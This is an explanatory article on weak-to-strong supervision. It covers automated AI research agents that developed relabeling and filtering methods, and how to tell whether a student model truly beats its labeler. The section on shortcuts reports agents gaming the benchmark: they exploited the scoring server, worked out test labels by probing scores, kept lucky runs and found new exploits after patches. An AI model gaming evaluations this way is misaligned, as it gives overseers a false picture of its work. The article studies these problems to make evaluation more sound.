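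The two efforts were not equal, since the researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and had more time. The agents also had some human guidance, because each started from a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR a little under three times the researchers' 0.23.

### Estimating the labeler's error rate for each example

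One of the agents' methods, *EM Posterior*, reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preference by relabeling the data:

1. The untrained student compares each pair of replies, A and B, under several prompt wordings and in both orders. Each comparison gives a margin, which measures how strongly the student favours A.
2. For each pair, the method records the labeler's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether they favour the same reply as the label.
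3. From these features, it estimates how often the labeler would pick A if A were better, and how often if B were better. It chooses the estimates that make the labeler's actual labels most probable.
4. Bayes' rule combines these rates with the student's own opinion to give a new probability that A is better.
5. The student trains on the new probabilities. The method then estimates the labeler's error rates again, using the trained student's predictions, and recomputes the probabilities. It does this twice.

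Suppose the labeler picks A, but the student gives A only a 40% chance of being better. If the labeler picks A 80% of the time when A is better and 30% of the time when B is better, the new probability is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.64

and the label stands. If the two rates are 55% and 45%, the label carries little information. The new probability is then 0.45, which slightly favours B.

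Like EM Posterior, Dawid and Skene's method alternates between estimating labels and estimating error rates, and CleanRM estimates separate error rates for each item. But CleanRM learns its rates from trusted labels, while EM Posterior can check the labeler only against the student. If the labeler and student both favour long replies, EM Posterior will treat their shared mistakes as reliable labels. Its results are also not exact probabilities, because it uses each label twice: one of the features in step 2 depends on the label.

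### Keeping the labels that fit the student's representation

*Overlap Density*, which reached 0.75, filters the labels instead. It represents each example by a list of numbers from inside the untrained student, then scores the example on four criteria:

- how well a simple classifier, trained on other examples, predicts its label from these numbers
- what share of the most similar examples have the same label
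- how closely packed the similar examples are
- how close the labeler's confidence is to a moderately high level, about 89%

The method combines the four scores, keeps the top half of the examples while balancing the two answers, and trains the student on the labeler's labels for that half.

The classifier is used like the held-out predictions in confident learning, and the comparison with similar examples is a vote among neighbours. The confidence criterion differs from Burns and colleagues' filter, which kept the labels the labeler was most sure of. The agents reasoned that a very confident label may rest on a shortcut and a very uncertain one may be noise.

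EleutherAI found little benefit from similar filters, but it usually dropped much less of the data. The agents could also keep adjusting their filter until the test score rose. Like the earlier filters, Overlap Density should miss systematic errors.

A third method reached 0.93. It favours labels that agree with a direction found inside the student without using any labels. It then makes small random changes to the student and moves towards those that make the student's choices more confident and less dependent on the order of the replies. The final prediction averages the predictions of 16 students. If the ceiling was the accuracy of a single student, part of this score may come from averaging.

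### Moving the methods to other tasks

Wen and colleagues used two methods that the agents had developed on chat preference to train new students on mathematics and code. They allowed changes to the methods' settings but not to their components. According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result was double that of the best method the researchers had tuned by hand. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code.

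Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the method relying heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. This fits the dispute condition for relabeling, which a student can meet on one task but not another.

The result on mathematics is good evidence that the best method does more than fit the chat data. But the exact figures may be somewhat high if the researchers used test scores to choose the settings for the new tasks.

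### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, with a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within chance variation.

The published accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. The more detailed write-up by Wen and colleagues identifies it as EM Posterior, which was one of the top methods but well short of the best. The trial therefore does not show that the method behind the 0.97 result fails on a larger model.

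Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first step of EM Posterior, where the base model's margins on the production data were too small to correct many labels. In the example above, if the student gave A a 50% chance, the new probability would be 0.73 with the more reliable labeler and 0.55 with the less reliable one. Both values favor the labeler's choice, so the method would not correct the label in either case.

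They suspect the model had more knowledge than they managed to bring out. They asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B, and did not try letting it reason first or scoring longer answers. Anthropic adds that the trial covered only one idea. These are plausible reasons to think the failure is not fundamental, but nobody has reported a successful second attempt. The trial also changed the model, the data and the training system together, so it cannot show whether size was the problem. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on.

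### What repeated scoring does to a result

The agents received a score for every submission, so the chat preference test helped determine which methods they developed and kept. The winning score on such a test is usually higher than the method would get on new data. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes. The best of several candidates wins partly by luck. More rounds of testing make it more likely that a useless change passes by chance. Later candidates also build on earlier scores, so the search gradually adapts to the test items.

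The first effect alone can be large. Suppose a labeler is right on 70% of items, the ceiling is 80%, and the test has 1,000 items. A student with a true accuracy of 75% would typically score about 1.4 points too high or too low by chance. If 100 equally good students made independent errors, the best score among them would be about 3.4 points too high on average, which would add 0.34 to the PGR. Students trained in similar ways make similar mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller.

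Sun and colleagues measured the inflation in an experiment where a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. The simplest system always kept the change that scored highest on the same 2,000 items. Over 30 runs, it accepted about 390 changes, and 75 of them brought no improvement on 50,000 fresh items. The measured final gain was 0.43 points too high, but the true gain was still 7.04 points.

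Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, also found less overfitting than theory allows. They had Claude agents develop models for eight datasets, with up to several hundred scored attempts on each. Scores on the reused data stayed close to scores on fresh data throughout. In 38 of 41 cases, a fresh agent given a description of the original agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens came within 5% of the original result or beat it. But when the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

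The weak-to-strong agents were between these two conditions. They did not have the test labels, but some exploited the scoring server. The rise from 0.23 to 0.97 is unlikely to be luck, especially given the result on mathematics, but 0.97 is probably an overestimate.

Returning less information limits the damage. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard for machine learning competitions that releases a new score only when a submission improves on the previous best. Bertran and colleagues told agents only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far, and the agents did at least as well as with full scores. If the seventh improvement comes on the 50th attempt, about 14 million different sequences of yes-or-no answers could have led to it. That is few enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the accuracy measured on 5,000 items is within 4.7 points of the true value.

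Limiting the number of submissions worked less well for Wen and colleagues. Only very strict limits, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours, suppressed the exploits. It is safer to keep the test out of the search altogether, as in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), where agents have to choose their models using training and validation data, and the operator runs the test only after they have finished.

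### Shortcuts that the second test did not catch

Some agents raised their scores without learning anything useful from the labeler. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it chose that. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped the programs by the model that had written them and learned which groups were usually right. Others trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the run that happened to score best. Agents also worked out a few test labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed.

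The researchers had not predicted any of these shortcuts, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the system. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that used shortcuts. They used chat preference for the main search because it was harder to exploit than the other two tasks.

The out-of-distribution tests in mathematics and code used harder problems, but methods that exploited shortcuts in the data still scored well, probably because the same shortcuts worked there. The most common answer can be right on a competition problem as well as on an easier one, and running a program reveals errors at any difficulty. Testing on harder problems therefore cannot show whether a student learned from its labeler. Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several datasets at once and testing the methods found on entirely new ones.

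### Evidence from later studies

The code and data are public, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Two later studies address parts of the question.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students trained on one preference dataset do well on others without further training. In one case, Qwen3-8B learned from a smaller model's labels on HelpSteer3, one of the datasets the agents had used. Its training included the paper's own remedy, which penalises the student for moving its internal representation away from the pretrained one. The student beat its labeler by 0.33 points on HelpSteer3 and by 4.69 on UltraFeedback, but was 2.61 points worse on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The remedy gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, but it did not make transfer reliable.

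Their results also include a PGR of 15.4, an example of how unreliable the measure becomes when the labeler is nearly as good as the ceiling.

The other study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), is a follow-up from Anthropic's research programme. It had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. The study tested whether methods found by agents carry over, but it was not a replication because the task did not involve a weak labeler. The agents never saw the test examples. They had to improve several benchmarks at once, and a monitor checked their code before each training run.

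For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This suggests that gains can carry over to larger models, although these methods were for a different task.

The number of benchmarks that agents optimised made a large difference. When they optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hidden instructions, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on a third.

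Near the top of the rankings, higher scores also stopped predicting better behaviour. For deception, an independent audit (lower is better) rated the untrained model 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the winner was only slightly better than the mid-ranked method, at 2.1 against 2.5. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each behaviour, so they leave open whether the benefit levels off.

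## How can one tell that the student really beats the labeler?

Researchers test whether a student beats its labeler by scoring both on a test set, but some of the test labels are wrong too. As with noisy training labels, random errors on questions with two possible answers shrink the differences between models without changing their order. If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a student that is right on 95% of the items scores 86%, and a labeler that is right on 85% scores 78%, so the student's lead shrinks from 10 points to 8. The performance gap recovered does not change on average, because its numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor.

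Random test errors therefore tend to hide a gain, while test errors that coincide with a competitor's own mistakes can create or reverse one. On a two-way question, a wrong answer always matches a wrong label, so

measured error = model's error + test labels' error − 2 × (share of items where both are wrong)

The table applies this formula to three invented cases. In each one, 10% of the test labels are wrong.

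| Test labels | Labeler, true and measured accuracy | Student, true and measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at random | 85%, measured as 78% | 95%, measured as 86% |
| Repeat the labeler's mistakes on 8% of items | 85%, measured as 91% | 95%, measured as 86% |
| Repeat the student's mistakes on 8% of items | 85%, measured as 78% | 85%, measured as 91% |

In the second case, the better student appears to lose. In the third, a student no better than its labeler appears to win by 13 points, which could happen if the judge that wrote the test labels has the same biases as the student.

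If the labeler also wrote the test labels, it scores 100% and no student can score higher. More accurate students may also get lower scores. Suppose the labeler is right on 80% of items. A student that corrects half of the labeler's mistakes and makes no new ones is 90% accurate and scores 90%, while one that corrects three quarters is 95% accurate but scores 85%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, on questions with two possible answers, ranking students by score exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy if every student is right wherever the labeler is.

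### How many test labels are wrong?

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used datasets. They used confident learning to flag suspect labels and showed each flagged example to five paid workers. If fewer than three workers agreed with the given label, they counted it as an error. By this count, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, with rates of 0.5% on CIFAR-10, 5.8% on ImageNet and 5.9% on CIFAR-100. Experts also found problems in 16% of a sample of ImageNet photographs that confident learning had not flagged, although in most of these the given label was one of several that fit.

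Errors of this size matter when the student's lead is small. In the experiments on human labels described earlier, co-teaching beat the CIFAR-100 workers by only 0.6 points, about a tenth of the rate of label errors in the test set.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the ImageNet labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but the ranking changed drastically when they scored the models only on the mislabeled photographs. On those photographs, the large network NASNet fell from first by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models had learned more of the systematic errors in the labels. However, a prediction cannot match both the wrong label and the corrected one, so matching more of the wrong labels leaves a model fewer chances to match the corrected ones, which explains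 part of the reversal. The corrections also favoured the ResNet family, because a ResNet-50 had proposed them and the subset contains only photographs where the workers accepted its proposal.

Tests for language models have similar problems. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty, because the answer key is wrong, the question is unclear, or there is no correct option or more than one. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty. After the researchers removed them, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to a tie for first. But only 43 questions remained, and first and fifth place were one question apart.

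In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned parts of 15 older benchmarks and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. Faulty questions accounted for 77% of the models' apparent errors on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, 48% on grade-school mathematics and 5% on high-school mathematics. The method misses any faulty question on which all the models give the official answer.

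### Audits that check only one side

An audit can introduce its own bias. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. They traced 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model. In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal.

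GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions. The model had failed all 86 in every attempt of an earlier run. It averaged about 96 right answers before the audit and about 91 after it, so the score rose because there were fewer questions. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but the auditors did not look for faults in the questions that the model was marked as getting right. On four of the six benchmarks, they reviewed only the model's apparent failures.

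The same procedure would be unfair when comparing a student with a labeler. If experts recheck only the items the student seems to have got wrong, they can correct test labels in the student's favour but never against it.

Models can help to find suspect test labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Stronger models usually match a correct label more often than weaker models do, and a wrong label less often. For each item, the method fits two curves for the probability that a model matches the label, one rising to 1 with ability and one falling to 0, and flags the item if the falling curve fits better. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged 81% of the 874 flagged items to be mislabeled or to have no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. If strong models share a mistake, the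 method will flag correct labels.

The audit also found a model that probably benefits from test errors. On preference benchmarks, one leading reward model agreed with 78% of the labels flagged as wrong, while other reward models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel could not tell whether the leading model's training data overlapped with the benchmarks or its developers had tuned it to them. On a test with 5% wrong labels, a difference of that size would raise a model's score by two points without making the model better.

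Automatic checks do not replace human ones. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), AI judges missed about a third of the wrong image labels that a human annotator found, and nearly all of them on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for image models.

### Only the disputes matter

Experts can compare a student with its labeler by rechecking only the test items on which the two disagree. As with relabeling, the other items don't affect the comparison, because the student and labeler are either both right or both wrong on them.

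Suppose the two give different answers on 150 of 1,000 test items, and the student is right on 90 of those and the labeler on 60. The student leads by 30 items, or 3 percentage points. If neither were better, each dispute would be like a coin toss, and the lead would typically vary by √150, or about 12 items. The test statistic is therefore

z = (90 − 60) / √150 = 2.4

which would occur by chance in fewer than 2% of comparisons between equals. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. A cruder test that compares the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of items would miss the difference. With accuracies of 83% and 80%, it gives a *z* of only 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

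The student's lead depends only on the labels of those 150 items, and would be the same even if the other 850 labels were all wrong. Each time an expert finds that a label wrongly favoured the student, the lead shrinks by two items. Four such corrections lower *z* to 1.8, fifteen produce a tie, and thirty give the labeler an equally clear win.

Disputed items are also more likely than average to have bad labels, because they tend to be difficult or ambiguous. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes an audit of a test in which systems identify the meaning of a word in a sentence. A panel of models flagged 363 of the 4,917 items because its predictions strongly contradicted their labels, and reviewers corrected 211 of the flagged items. The paper notes that when leading systems are within a point of each other, label errors of a few percent start to decide their ranking.

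In a fair review, experts see both answers to each dispute, meaning each case where the student and labeler disagree, without knowing which answer is the student's, and they can accept both or neither. If there are too many disputes to review, a random sample is enough. Reviewing about 195 disputes gives an 80% chance of a significant result if the student truly wins 60% of them, but it takes about 780 if the student wins 55%.

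Trusted labels for the items on which the student and the labeler disagree show which is more accurate and by how much, but not how accurate either one is. Measuring that also requires trusted labels for a sample of the items on which they agree. Calculating the performance gap recovered requires a second review, covering the items on which the labeler disagrees with the student trained on true labels.

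### Why unlabeled data cannot settle it

Without trusted labels, a developer can count how often the student and the labeler disagree but cannot tell which is right. Li and Cai prove that this holds even with unlimited unlabeled data. They construct two scenarios in which the labeler and the student each behave the same way in both, yet the student is better than the labeler in one and worse in the other.

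In their example, each item has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each +1 or −1 at random. The labeler answers 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student cannot represent *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. The true value is ½*u* + *v* in the first world and its negative, −½*u* − *v*, in the second. The table shows the average squared errors of the labeler and the student in each world.

| | Labeler's error | Student's error | Student's gain |
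|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| Second world | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

The student drops *v* from the labeler's answers. This removes a correct part of them in the first world and a mistake in the second. Nobody who sees only the items and the answers can tell which world they are in, so any method without trusted labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two. The example is artificial, since always answering zero would beat both the labeler and the student, but the reason behind it is general. For squared error,

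gain = average of (labeler's answer² − student's answer²) − 2 × average of [true value × (labeler's answer − student's answer)]

Unlabeled data are enough to calculate the first average, which is 1 in both worlds. The second average depends on the true values. It is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second, so the gain is −1 or 3.

A small trusted set only has to estimate that second average. As in the review of disputes, items on which the labeler and student give the same answer contribute nothing to it. The number of trusted labels needed to tell a gain from a loss grows with the noise in those labels and with the inverse square of the gain, so a gain half as large takes four times as many labels to detect. In simulations by Li and Cai, a little over 100 trusted labels were enough to get the sign of the gain right in 90% of runs. When many unrelated comparisons had to be judged at once,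 the number needed rose from 175 for two comparisons to 749 for 256.

Their results cover squared error and linear students, and their tests used only synthetic data. They also warn that a random trusted set may miss rare kinds of items. If sarcastic reviews make up 1% of the data, a random sample of 100 reviews has a 37% chance of containing none.

### How much can a judge save?

Trusted labels are expensive, so developers often let a language model grade the student, but the average of its grades is usually biased. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the direction of the bias from the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose these are 90% and 70%. If a model is right 60% of the time, the judge accepts 66% of its answers (54% that are right and 12% that are wrong). If a model is right 90% of the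 time, the judge accepts 84% (81% that are right and 3% that are wrong). This judge overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any above it, so the second model's 30-point lead shrinks to 18 points.

Anyone who knows the two rates can correct the bias. For the second model, (84% − 30%)/60% recovers its true accuracy of 90%. But the rates can differ between models. If the judge rejects only half of the student's wrong answers because it makes similar mistakes, it accepts 86% of the student's answers, and the same correction gives 93% instead of 90%. Developers should estimate the rates separately for the student and the labeler.

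A related method, prediction-powered inference, uses the judge to grade many answers and a few trusted labels to measure the judge's bias for that model. Suppose the judge accepts 84% of 10,000 answers. On 500 further answers with trusted labels, it accepts 83%, while 88% are right. The judge's acceptance rate is 5 percentage points too low on the labeled answers, so the corrected estimate is 89%.

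Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any unbiased method of this kind can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones, the judge can multiply the value of each trusted label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the judge's grades are right no more often than the student's answers, ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most 2. 500 trusted labels can then be worth no more than 1,000, however many answers the judge grades. In tests on MMLU and chatbot replies, the factor was often well below 2, and it exceeded 2 only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

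A judge's agreement with the truth is a poor measure of its usefulness. If the student is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its grades contain no information. Without a correction for bias, even very high agreement may not be enough to rank two models. In the worst case, a judge's grades can confirm a 3-point lead only if they are right more than 98.5% of the time for both the student and the labeler.

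The limit is looser when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the student, which can happen when checking an answer is easier than finding one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, the factor can be up to 4.

### Using many judges

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues that developers with several judges should keep them all, rather than only the most accurate as they often do, if some trusted labels are available. The method uses those labels to weight each judge's vote by its past accuracy, then adjusts the combined score so that answers given a 70% chance of being right are right about 70% of the time. A judge that is right on only 30% of two-way comparisons is as useful as one that is right on 70%, because the method can reverse its votes.

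On four benchmarks with 38 to 174 judges, the full panel usually gave better probabilities than the three, five or ten most accurate judges. On RewardBench 2, for example, the average log loss was 0.006 with all the judges and 0.013 with the best five. The adjustment needed about 30 trusted labels to work well.

However, these losses seem too low. On JudgeBench, the full panel's loss was 0.016, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 98%. Before the adjustment, the same votes picked the right answer only 74% of the time, and an adjustment that mainly rescales one score would not normally make them almost perfect. The right answer may have usually been in the same position in the data, which would have let the method learn the position. The experiments are therefore weak evidence for the size of the benefit. Without the adjustment, the five best judges were right more often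 than the full panel on JudgeBench (79% against 74%). Li also limits the recommendation to tasks with trusted labels.

### When nobody knows better than the student

The hardest case is a student that may be better than every available expert. Reviewing disputes can still work, because the reviewers do not have to be more accurate than the student. They only have to judge more than half of the disputes correctly and make mistakes that favour neither side. Suppose the student is right in 60% of disputes and the reviewers judge correctly 70% of the time. They will then side with the student in 54% of disputes. This smaller margin over 50% raises the number of disputes needed from about 195 to about 1,200.

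But reviewers' mistakes may well favour either the labeler or the student. If the labeler and the reviewers are people with the same training, they may share misconceptions that the student has overcome, and the review will then count the student's corrections as errors. If the reviewers are language models, they may share the student's misconceptions instead. Collecting more answers without knowing the truth cannot settle which has happened, as the two worlds of Li and Cai show, so other evidence is needed.

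Later outcomes can show whether the student or the labeler was right. If the labeler is a radiologist, for example, a biopsy can show whether a patient had cancer. But if doctors follow the radiologist's advice, they will order a biopsy when only the radiologist reports cancer, and rarely when only the student does, so the results will mostly cover one kind of disagreement. To compare the two fairly, doctors would have to follow up a random sample of both kinds. Outcomes may also take years to appear, and by then developers may have replaced the student.

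**Proofs and tests.** A computer can check every step of a formal proof, even if no person could have found it. Running a program can show that it fails on a given input. Checking is much easier than solving in these tasks, so the limit on judges does not apply. However, a formal proof may establish a slightly different theorem from the one intended, and a program can pass every test and still contain a security hole. Automatic checks can also reject correct answers, as the physics audit found.

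One can test a student's consistency by asking it both a question and its negation. If it answers "yes" to both, one of the answers must be wrong, so a student that contradicts itself on 12% of such pairs is wrong on at least 6% of the answers. Contradictions can disprove a claim of high accuracy, but their absence doesn't prove it. A student that takes all sarcasm literally may misread it every time without contradicting itself, and a student with fewer contradictions than its labeler may still make more mistakes.

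Researchers can compare the student with the labeler on easier problems, which experts can solve given enough time, while the labeler works quickly or without help. They can also construct some hard problems from their answers, for example by multiplying two large prime numbers and asking for the factors. The results may not extend to problems whose answers nobody knows, so it helps to compare several levels of difficulty. If the student is right in 70% of its disagreements with the labeler on easy problems, 62% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, its advantage may disappear on harder problems still. If the share stays near 70%, the case for the student is stronger, but a new kind of problem could still expose a systematic error that the easier ones did not. Easy problems need testing too, because Vendrow and colleagues found that leading models of early 2025 still made mistakes on simple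 questions after the faulty ones had been removed.
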